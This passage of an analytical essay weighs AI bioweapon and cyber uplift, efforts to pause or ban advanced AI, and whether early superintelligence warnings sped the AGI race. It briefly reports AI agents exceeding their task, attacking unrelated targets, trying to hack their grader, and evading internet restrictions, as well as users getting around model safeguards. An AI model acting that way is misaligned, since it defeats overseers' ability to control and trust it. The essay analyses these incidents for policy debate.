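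Much better models have appeared since then. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that bad advice, and not only a lack of practical skill, explained part of the failure. Models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. The researchers thought a new trial might find a larger benefit, but nobody appears to have published one.

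Difficulty using models well may also hold novices back. On a virology test described in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, but the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices got much less out of the models than they could have, and this barrier may shrink as models become easier to use.

Developers have become more worried about people who already have skills and money. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its assessment concerns a different group of users from the novices in the trial.

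There is some evidence of attempted misuse, but experts disagree about what it means. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). *Anthropic Park 2*, by Wain-Hobson, collected the reactions. The virologist Marc Eloit thought people could have done everything in the examples without AI, but that AI put the methods within reach of more people. Another scientist called the work "just basic research". Wain-Hobson objected that in all five cases the users had tried to hide who they were and get around the model's restrictions. That is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not show that any of them was making a weapon.

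The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. According to the plan, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, in computing credits, access to models and technical support. This is close to what Bostrom recommended for biology in 2002, but the lab has only just begun.

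Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists two other new defences: American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and a start-up's model that, the company says, can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. The DNA rules could help even if AI never produces a better vaccine, because a person with a dangerous design would still need the material to make it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra said that AI was reshaping biotechnology "for good and for bad". So far the published evidence does not show which effect is larger.

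### Computer security

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level of danger in its safety framework. The rating describes what the model could do without restrictions, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to its full abilities.

The same skill is useful to defenders, who need to find weaknesses before attackers do. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reported that an OpenAI model had found 948 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, and 81 new ones in the Firefox browser. Max Justicz, who studies security as a hobby, took two hours with an older OpenAI model to find a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a version of Linux. He reported it and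 the maintainers fixed it, but someone else could have used a similar discovery to take over servers.

Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies and researchers access to its models so that they can find and fix security flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported an analysis by Patrick Garrity, a security researcher. By November, Anthropic's public figures showed 37,966 findings. Garrity counted 5,276 distinct, valid flaws on its detailed public list, of which only 217, about 4%, were marked as fixed. Anthropic said it did not have enough people to check the findings. It had begun sending unverified reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for them, which moved some of that work to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 reports and found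 that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

The count of repairs may be too low, since companies can fix their own software without announcing it. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* gives a far larger total, 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July, so the two totals must count different things. The editorial argues that defenders are ahead for now, citing a Google report that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of the year. That figure is encouraging, though it can include only attacks that somebody noticed. The editorial also says many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to repair critical flaws.

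OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits have had more success with a project in which engineers check the AI's work. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reported that by late October the project had produced 1,995 findings and 679 repairs, of which maintainers had accepted 466. Trail of Bits found that more than 130 accepted changes had caused 21 new faults, none of which broke a security protection. Without close supervision the results can be worse. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complicated flaws under various conditions. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program worked. Six difficult cases cannot show how AI performs on ordinary ones, but a mistaken repair could do the most harm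 with flaws of this kind.

These delays bear on Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would shorten the period of vulnerability. If AI finds a flaw in an hour but the repair still takes 45 days, finding it faster does little to reduce exposure, and may increase it if attackers find the same flaw. A superintelligence might write perfect repairs, but organisations would still have to trust and install them.

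OpenAI says defenders have a short time to act before more capable hacking models become easier to obtain. Its approach resembles Bostrom's plan to restrict assemblers until a shield was ready, but access to software is harder to control. Justicz said he had joined OpenAI's programme for defenders by uploading a photo of his driving licence, and attackers can remove the safeguards from openly available models and use those.

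If AI makes these attacks easier, it also makes it harder to decide how long to wait for superintelligence. The survival formula favours an earlier launch when background risk is higher, but it treats that risk as independent of AI. Slowing AI would not have stopped anyone from building a molecular assembler, but it could delay the models that help people attack computers or design viruses. A danger that comes from AI can therefore be a reason to slow down, even if an equal danger from nanotechnology would have been a reason to hurry.

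## Whether AI development could be stopped

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued against trying to slow AI development. He assumed that a small team with ordinary computers might build advanced AI, so nobody could identify everyone who would have to agree to slow down.

### How many builders there are

A ban is much easier to keep when few people could break it. Suppose each possible builder has a 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is about 77% if there are five builders and about 0.6% if there are a hundred.

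According to the research group Epoch AI, developers in September 2026 were training the leading models in data centres that drew hundreds of megawatts, and only a few firms ran these sites. A government can find a site that size because it needs a large power supply and a huge number of specialised chips. In this respect it resembles a uranium plant more than the small laboratories that worried Joy.

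This advantage may not last. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year. If it fell threefold a year, a system that needs a 300-megawatt data centre today would need about 1.2 megawatts after five years. After eight years it would need about 46 kilowatts, and the equipment would fit in one room. Inspectors who watched only the biggest sites would then miss most of the people able to build such a system.

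But the first developer to reach a new level of ability may still need an enormous data centre, and the cost of reaching that level afterwards falls partly because researchers find better methods. A halt would therefore be easiest to enforce before anyone has built the dangerous system. To last, it would also have to slow the research that makes such systems cheaper, as Yudkowsky recognised in *AGI Ruin*.

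### Shulman's comparison with nuclear weapons

People who expected an intelligence explosion often answered calls for regulation by pointing to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how similar the two cases are. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that governments would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to cooperate.

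Governments would gain more from an agreement on AI partly because coming second could be far worse than in earlier arms races. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs between 1945 and 1964, and a country slightly behind in ordinary military technology can usually still deter an attack with older weapons. After an intelligence explosion, a rival only a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. The same danger gives each government a strong reason to race if it doubts that an agreement will hold.

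AI could also cause a catastrophe during its development. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk to everyone. Shulman and Armstrong argued that with AI, the whole world would share the risk of an accident, while the winner of the race to develop it would keep most of the benefits.

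They saw verification as the main obstacle. Like Yudkowsky, they thought AI research needed no rare materials, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every participating country. A government that secretly produced an intelligence explosion might also become strong enough to ignore any sanctions, so inspectors would have to catch it beforehand.

The growth of data centres has made part of this problem easier, since inspectors can start with them. Hiding an AI project may also be harder than in 1999, when Yudkowsky considered moving his abroad to escape regulation. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites Shulman's paper in arguing that private developers become less likely to stay hidden as government surveillance improves. It adds that other countries might not tolerate a safe haven.

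*Racing to the Precipice*, a later paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each able to go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so can more information about how far each team has got. Inspectors who published each project's progress but had no power to stop it might therefore make the race more dangerous. They would do better to check whether everyone was staying below an agreed limit.

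### Grace's answers to the objections

Many people who feared AI gave little thought to slowing its development. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that they should at least consider trying to stop people from building dangerous AI systems, not only try to build a safe one first.

The usual objection to slowing AI was that it is too hard. Grace replied that people working on technical safety take on enormous difficulties with enthusiasm, and that slowing AI is not obviously much harder than what they are attempting. They hope to design an acceptably safe machine that could take over the world, and to do so before anyone else designs a dangerous one. This is a fair reply to people who dismiss slowing down without looking into it, but it doesn't show that either project is likely to succeed.

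She also rejected the charge of Luddism, according to a reader's list of her points in the discussion of *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Choosing which technologies to develop is different from opposing technology, so someone can want better vaccines while opposing superintelligence.

Another objection was that careful developers who slow down will let careless ones take the lead. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argued that the comparison with an arms race is misleading because one side can win an ordinary arms race, while the winner of a race to build AI may be the AI itself.

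Her point changes the calculation but doesn't always reverse it. Suppose a government values its own victory at 100, its rival's victory at 40 and extinction at zero. If racing carries a 70% risk that the government's AI kills everybody and otherwise brings victory, it is worth 30. Holding back is worth 32 if the rival then proceeds carefully, with a 20% risk, but only 12 if the rival keeps racing with a 70% risk. The government should therefore hold back only if it has good reason to think the rival will become more careful. An agreement with inspections is meant to provide that reason.

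Some readers worried that a slowdown would let computing power accumulate, so that AI would advance more suddenly once the slowdown ended. This is a serious objection to a short pause in training that leaves chip factories running, but a weaker one to a long halt that also limits the supply of chips.

Slowing AI became a much more common goal among AI safety researchers around the time of Grace's 2022 essay, though it is hard to tell how much of the change she caused.

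### MIRI's turn to a halt

MIRI, which had once planned to build the first superintelligence, changed its mind soon afterwards. In its January 2024 strategy update, it explained that until recently it had put more hope in a technical solution because an enforceable international agreement would so obviously be difficult. It then lost much of that hope. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was nine years until AGI.

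Politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In 2013 Yudkowsky had doubted that politicians could understand it at all. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic later signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the majority leader of the United States Senate opened a forum there by asking those present how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

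MIRI still thought political efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. If governments would not agree to a halt, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. One staff member disagreed. She did not expect substantial regulation within three years, and thought MIRI would achieve more through technical research that regulators could use.

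The update also admitted that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to end the halt. Nate Soares, then one of MIRI's leaders, suggested that researchers could use the time to enhance human intelligence, since the risks would be lower and success would be easier to recognise. By December 2024, MIRI (2024) described an extinction-level catastrophe as "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research internationally.

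Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument for general readers in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October, a public statement signed by prominent scientists and many others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research, but people could keep using existing AI. Much of the plan concerns verification because the parties do not trust one another. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher proposed an international body to monitor developers. He considered imposing sanctions on violators or destroying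 their infrastructure.

Unlike the plan Yudkowsky called hopeless in 2008, this one would not need everyone's consent, because the coalition could put pressure on countries that refused to join, much as Bostrom had proposed for assemblers in 2002. The plan's weakest part is probably the limit on research. Scher acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, and a new training method leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre does.

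### Pauses by single firms

In 2026, leading companies began to stop some of their own work, mainly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

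OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only with additional safeguards.

Anthropic's delay is more informative because no particular incident forced it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number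 of researchers from improving its models to making them safer.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise is weak evidence that pausing does a company little financial harm, but it does count against the idea that investors punish every delay.

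The delay was small compared with the pace of progress. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. Anthropic delayed only one stage of training, but even if it had stopped everything for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would have brought about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

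### A slowdown by several firms

A slowdown by several firms would remove some of the pressure on each of them. In March 2023 an open letter asked every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months, and none did. Amodei thought a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He wrote that it was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

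In July 2026 another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, gave the idea its current name. In August the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He called the comparison imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement.

On 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In his essay of that day, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and those countries would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step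 immediately. He wrote that the second would need help from governments because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Governments gave little of that help. Later in September, six technology companies signed a White House accord with President Trump that recommended outside checks on their work, but it was voluntary, and Trump refused to slow AI development. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

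By November Amodei wanted a law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The law would also let the government block models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Congress had not passed such a law by the start of December.

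The companies' statements show that competitors can agree in public that they are going too fast, but not yet that the industry has slowed down. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed compares one year with the next, so it cannot be used to tell whether the September promises had any effect.

### An enforced ban

Nobody has tried an enforced international ban on advanced AI. The events of 2026 are therefore direct evidence only about pauses by single firms and, more weakly, voluntary slowdowns. Trump's refusal shows that one important government was unwilling to slow down at the time, but not whether inspectors could enforce a ban if governments wanted one.

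Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the last claim more than he argues for it.

By Amodei's own figures, the United States would also find it difficult to slow down alone for as long as he would like. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, so a delay of a year or two could use up all of it unless China slowed down as well. He hopes chip export controls will help preserve the lead.

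In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thought even two years would be too short. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believe that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, which will probably require a deal with China. They want the United States to pause AI research to gain time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo described such a deal in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each side would verify the other's compliance, and both would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions.

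The risk of pausing first is that China could use the time to catch up. Lifland answers that if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing, and try to slow China down.

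## Whether the promise of rescue sped up the race to AGI

A deal between the United States and China would have to restrain companies whose founders knew the warnings about superintelligence and built AI anyway. Gregory wrote in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that the people most worried about AI safety became "the ones accelerating toward AGI". Some critics think that warning ambitious people that the first superintelligence would save or doom the world helped cause this by giving them a reason to build it first.

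### How a warning becomes a reason to build

The promise of rescue could have sped up the race even if nobody was greedy or careless. Suppose someone believes that superintelligence is coming whatever people do, that the first one will settle humanity's future, and that their own team would be more careful than its rivals. They may well conclude that they have a duty to join the race. Fear and hope both give them reasons to join, since a careless winner might kill everybody and a careful one might end disease.

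*Most Technologies Aren't Races* explains why people rarely reason like this about other inventions. Nobody in the American government plans car policy around beating China in a "car race". People who talk about an AI race usually assume either that an unaligned AI could destroy humanity or that AI could set off extremely rapid technological progress. The essay adds that the safety reason for winning had no practical force when it was written, because nobody knew how to align an AI. Without a way to do that, even a careful team that finishes first protects nobody. Yudkowsky had accepted this condition since 2002, but it is easy to remember his case for being first and forget the condition.

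Even a team that really is more careful can do harm by joining the race. Suppose a company already working on AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finishes first, and a new team would have a 30% chance. If the two are equally likely to finish first, the new team's arrival cuts the overall risk to 40%. But competition may make both hurry. If that adds 15 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 55%, which is higher than the 50% risk without the new team.

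The new team may also overestimate how careful it is. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one participant thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, it might be right to get there first with a design that was actually aligned. Dai would not endorse even this, because people tend to think of themselves as good and careful and of others as evil and reckless. If the new team in the example is no more careful than the company, joining the race brings no benefit, and any extra haste makes things worse.

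### Separating three possible causes

Dai claims that MIRI's plan "predictably inspired" DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. Byrnes replied that this conflates Yudkowsky's decision to try to build a Friendly AI with his decision to tell people loudly how important superintelligence would be. MIRI could have worked on Friendly AI without giving talks, and Yudkowsky could have given the talks without planning to build anything.

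Byrnes doubted that trying to build Friendly AI had sped up the race much. He said he would be surprised if Demis Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind partly to beat MIRI. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI never to build powerful AI, and he noted that DeepMind took a very different technical approach. Byrnes was guessing as an outsider, but his view fits OpenAI's founding emails, in which Google is the rival to beat.

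Publicity is a more plausible cause. Byrnes saw an initially strong case that it had brought superintelligence closer, although it had also helped create the field of alignment research. He had mixed feelings about this trade-off. By default he favoured telling people when their lives are at risk, and he noted that in 2004 Dai himself had recommended publicising the dangers of unsafe AI. Any such warning also publicises how powerful AI could be, but it probably encourages fewer people to build AI when it comes with a request not to than when it comes with a plan to do so.

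Byrnes counted personal introductions as part of the publicity, but they could have had a separate effect. An investor may back a company because someone he trusts introduced the founders, whether or not he accepts any theory about superintelligence. An introduction is also easier to check, since it happened on a particular occasion and one can see whether money followed.

### DeepMind

Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. According to a footnote in Dai's post, which relies on another article, Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky. Legg himself told TIME that while working as a software engineer more than two decades ago, he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and predicted a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He has not changed that estimate since. Both accounts may be true.

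If the talk influenced Legg, it probably did so by exciting him. In 2000, Yudkowsky did not yet accept most of the danger, so this earliest link to the race depends on the promise of rescue.

The evidence about funding is more concrete. *Book Review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, describes how DeepMind's founders looked for their first investors in America. Legg took Hassabis to the institute's Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them to Peter Thiel, a technology investor and one of the institute's main donors, who put money into DeepMind. Dai looked for an explanation of why Yudkowsky made the introduction but found none.

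Thiel's support mattered more because few investors would have considered the idea. Legg told TIME that a lot of people found that sort of thing "completely bonkers", and most AI researchers dismissed his predictions until quite recently. But Legg and Hassabis had already decided to start the company and were at the conference, where somebody else might have introduced them to Thiel or to another investor who believed in the idea. If finding the money some other way had taken an extra year, the introduction brought DeepMind forward by a year. Its effect on the rest of the field would have been smaller at first, though it could have grown as others reacted to DeepMind.

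The Singularity Institute's warning about AI also helped persuade Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, to fund both AI safety work and companies that build AI. GiveWell (2011) published a conversation in which Tallinn told Karnofsky that the institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. He considered this by far its most important contribution, since the AI developers he talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem. Tallinn became an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. He also gave money to AI safety research and helped found two organisations that study existential risk.

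### OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed people who thought the first AGI would give its owner enormous power. A conference early in 2015 was meant to bring AI researchers into the conversation about risk. Researchers such as Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever attended, as did people worried about AI, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. A speaker in *EP 7* of the podcast *The Last Invention* recalls that the two groups mostly did not talk to each other and that each suspected the other of being crazy or reckless. By the end of the year, Musk and Sutskever had helped found OpenAI.

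The timing does not show that the meeting led to the company. Musk was already worried, and had publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the summer before. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the same book in a February 2015 blog post, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These recommendations are good evidence that the warnings reached two of OpenAI's founders before they started it, although the warnings came from Bostrom as well as Yudkowsky.

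Altman's reasoning appears in emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. In June he proposed that its mission be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement".

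Like Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, this plan assumes that nobody can stop AI and that it matters a great deal who builds it first. But Altman left out Yudkowsky's condition that the builders must first know how to make the machine safe. He treated safety as a requirement the project would meet along the way, much as Yudkowsky had in 1999.

The emails also suggest that fear of a rival mattered more than any hope of rescue from nanotechnology or war. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and they objected to a company structure that would let Musk do so. Bostrom had described a singleton as a possible protector, but OpenAI's founders saw it mainly as a danger. They accepted Bostrom's view that whoever came first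 might gain control, and concluded that they had to compete.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for accelerating AGI.

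Altman was in a position to know why he had helped start OpenAI. But by 2023 Yudkowsky was one of the company's harshest critics, and it suited Altman to suggest that his critic had helped create it. Altman also couldn't have known directly about everyone else who might have accelerated AGI. His remark about DeepMind agrees with the account of the introduction to Thiel, but his claim about OpenAI rests mainly on his own word, because the May 2015 email does not mention Yudkowsky. All three of his examples concern publicity and introductions, not MIRI's attempt to build its own AI.

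In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the launch of OpenAI had destroyed a new spirit of cooperation by turning AI into a contest over who would have it. This is evidence that he did not intend the race to AGI, but people may have acted on his argument in ways he opposed.

### Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should think and behave, Anthropic calls its decision to build powerful AI a "calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic also argued that some safety research requires access to the most capable models.

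This argument is more modest than Yudkowsky's. For the bet to succeed, it may be enough for Anthropic to learn how to make large models safer and to show other companies and governments what is possible. Anthropic does not have to be first or to prevent anyone else from building AI. Amodei had been one of the sceptics in the 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky, so he did not simply adopt MIRI's plan.

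The bet depends on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, and a company that acts on that premise can make it more likely to come true. Anthropic was aware of this problem. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a commercial rush. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the rush, which supports the claim that others would go ahead anyway. But OpenAI was one of those others, and several of Anthropic's founders had worked there on the language models that preceded ChatGPT.

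Google's purchase of DeepMind worried the founders of OpenAI, and disagreement about OpenAI's direction led to Anthropic. An early push from the promise of rescue could therefore have had a large effect, even if it was small at the time. That effect is harder to measure because the founders had other reasons to act at every step.

### Critics of racing for safety

Dai thought the plan to build Friendly AI had encouraged competitors and made it very hard for advocates of pausing or stopping AI to attract attention and resources. One participant in the discussion entered the field after reading Yudkowsky's writings around 2011. He recalled believing that AI research was accelerating and nobody could stop it, so researchers had to prepare a minimal AGI that could shut down the rest of the field. He now sees many flaws in that view and does not know why he held it. Dai also suspected that Yudkowsky's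 optimism about Friendly AI had helped sideline proposals to make people smarter first, but admitted he had no direct evidence.

People had plenty of other reasons to dismiss a pause. Grace listed some that she had heard, including that slowing AI was futile, that nobody could convince AI professors of the danger, and that faster progress might be safer because it would be smoother. She had also heard people ask whether humanity should never build powerful AI and "die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". That objection closely resembles Moravec's 1988 argument and relies on the promise of rescue. The others would have discouraged people from seeking a pause even if the institute had never tried to build anything.

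One commenter strongly disagreed with Dai. She thought people did need to race to build a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, and saw no conflict between racing and also trying to ban unsafe AI. When someone compared her position to OpenAI's, she said that by racing she meant solving the alignment problem as fast as possible, in cooperation with others. A critic answered that MIRI had kept its research closed and had not trusted anyone else to build a superintelligence. Only a race against other people gives researchers a reason to cut corners, but the two kinds of race are hard to separate when researchers who work quickly and cooperatively also believe that the first system will determine everything.

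Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, described the resulting split in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). People in "Camp A" want to race to superintelligence safely. They say superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so their own company or country should build it first. People in "Camp B" do not want anyone to race, because they fear extinction, tyranny or a loss of human control. He thought Camp A tended to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wanted binding safety standards like those for medicines.

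Tegmark's main evidence was the difference in who signed two public statements. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, and none did. So a person can agree that AI might kill everybody and still build it. Tegmark did not think employment explained everything, since someone at a leading company had privately told him they would sign if they did not fear the professional consequences.

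A commenter who works at OpenAI had other reasons for not signing. He thought the statement was too vague, because people don't agree on what superintelligence is or what it means to develop it separately from AI in general. He also feared that a prohibition would lead companies or countries to work in secret. A person could have these doubts about whether a ban would work without wanting to win a race.

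Other readers objected to dividing people into camps. One feared that the post would deepen the polarisation it described. Another suggested grouping people by whether they thought it nearly impossible to stop the race or to build superintelligence safely during it, and added a group that wanted to fund both kinds of work. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls Tegmark's framing counterproductive and replaces the camps with plans, which makes it easier to see how one person could support parts of both. A reader sceptical of the middle group replied that hardly anybody in it behaved as they claimed. He thought many who talked about working on alignment in fact supported racing.

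The most direct support for the charge came from a commenter who had once believed in building AI "before someone evil" did. He gave up this view when he realised how hard it was to align an AI. His experience suggests that the argument for being first can motivate people but loses its force for someone who takes the technical difficulty seriously.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, made a broader criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The paper connects these overlapping movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Globaia's explainer on the movements lists the Singularity Institute and its summits under singularitarianism.

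Gebru and Torres fault the promise of utopia as much as the fear of extinction. They argue that people from these movements made AGI look like a goal that needed no justification, and supplied much of the money for it. In their view, companies then use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for systems that concentrate power and harm marginalised groups. They also argue that engineers cannot properly test the safety of an undefined system that is supposed to do everything. They recommend building systems for specific tasks.

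The argument about testing is good regardless of the history of these movements. The history is weaker evidence, because a goal with disreputable origins can still be worth pursuing, and because the label covers people who reached opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky, for example, wants to ban the systems that others in the bundle are funding. But both sides believe superintelligence will decide humanity's future. That shared belief matters more to the question of who started the race than their disagreement about what to do.

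### What would have happened otherwise

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* credits Yudkowsky and LessWrong with shaping today's network of AI safety researchers. It traces a second line of influence to the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and to the effective altruism movement, many of whose ideas came from philosophers in Oxford. So even if the warnings sped up the race, they also gave alignment research an earlier start, though other people might have begun it later.

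The value of that head start is hard to judge. If the warnings started the field fifteen years early and brought AGI forward by five, researchers would have gained ten years. But the early years would have helped little if researchers spent them on methods that did not apply to the systems companies built. In 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on its main research programme, and much of the most useful evidence about large models became available only once such models existed.

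Alignment research may also have sped up the race directly. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a method for training an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They wanted to teach machines goals that nobody could easily write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which made the technology far more useful to customers. Others might soon have found a similar technique anyway.

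Much of the race had nothing to do with the institute. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, including Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, and Google bought their small company a few months later. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. Better chips and the prospect of profit would have attracted companies to these methods anyway. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported Hassabis's view that AI is arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, with countries competing as well. He feared a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories.

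These facts make it very likely that a large AI industry would exist today even if Yudkowsky had never written anything. They are weaker evidence of when companies would have started aiming at AGI. OpenAI spent several years enlarging its language models before they earned much money, and a company that wanted only an ordinary return might have waited. Profit better explains the scale of the race after ChatGPT than why OpenAI was ready to release ChatGPT in 2022.

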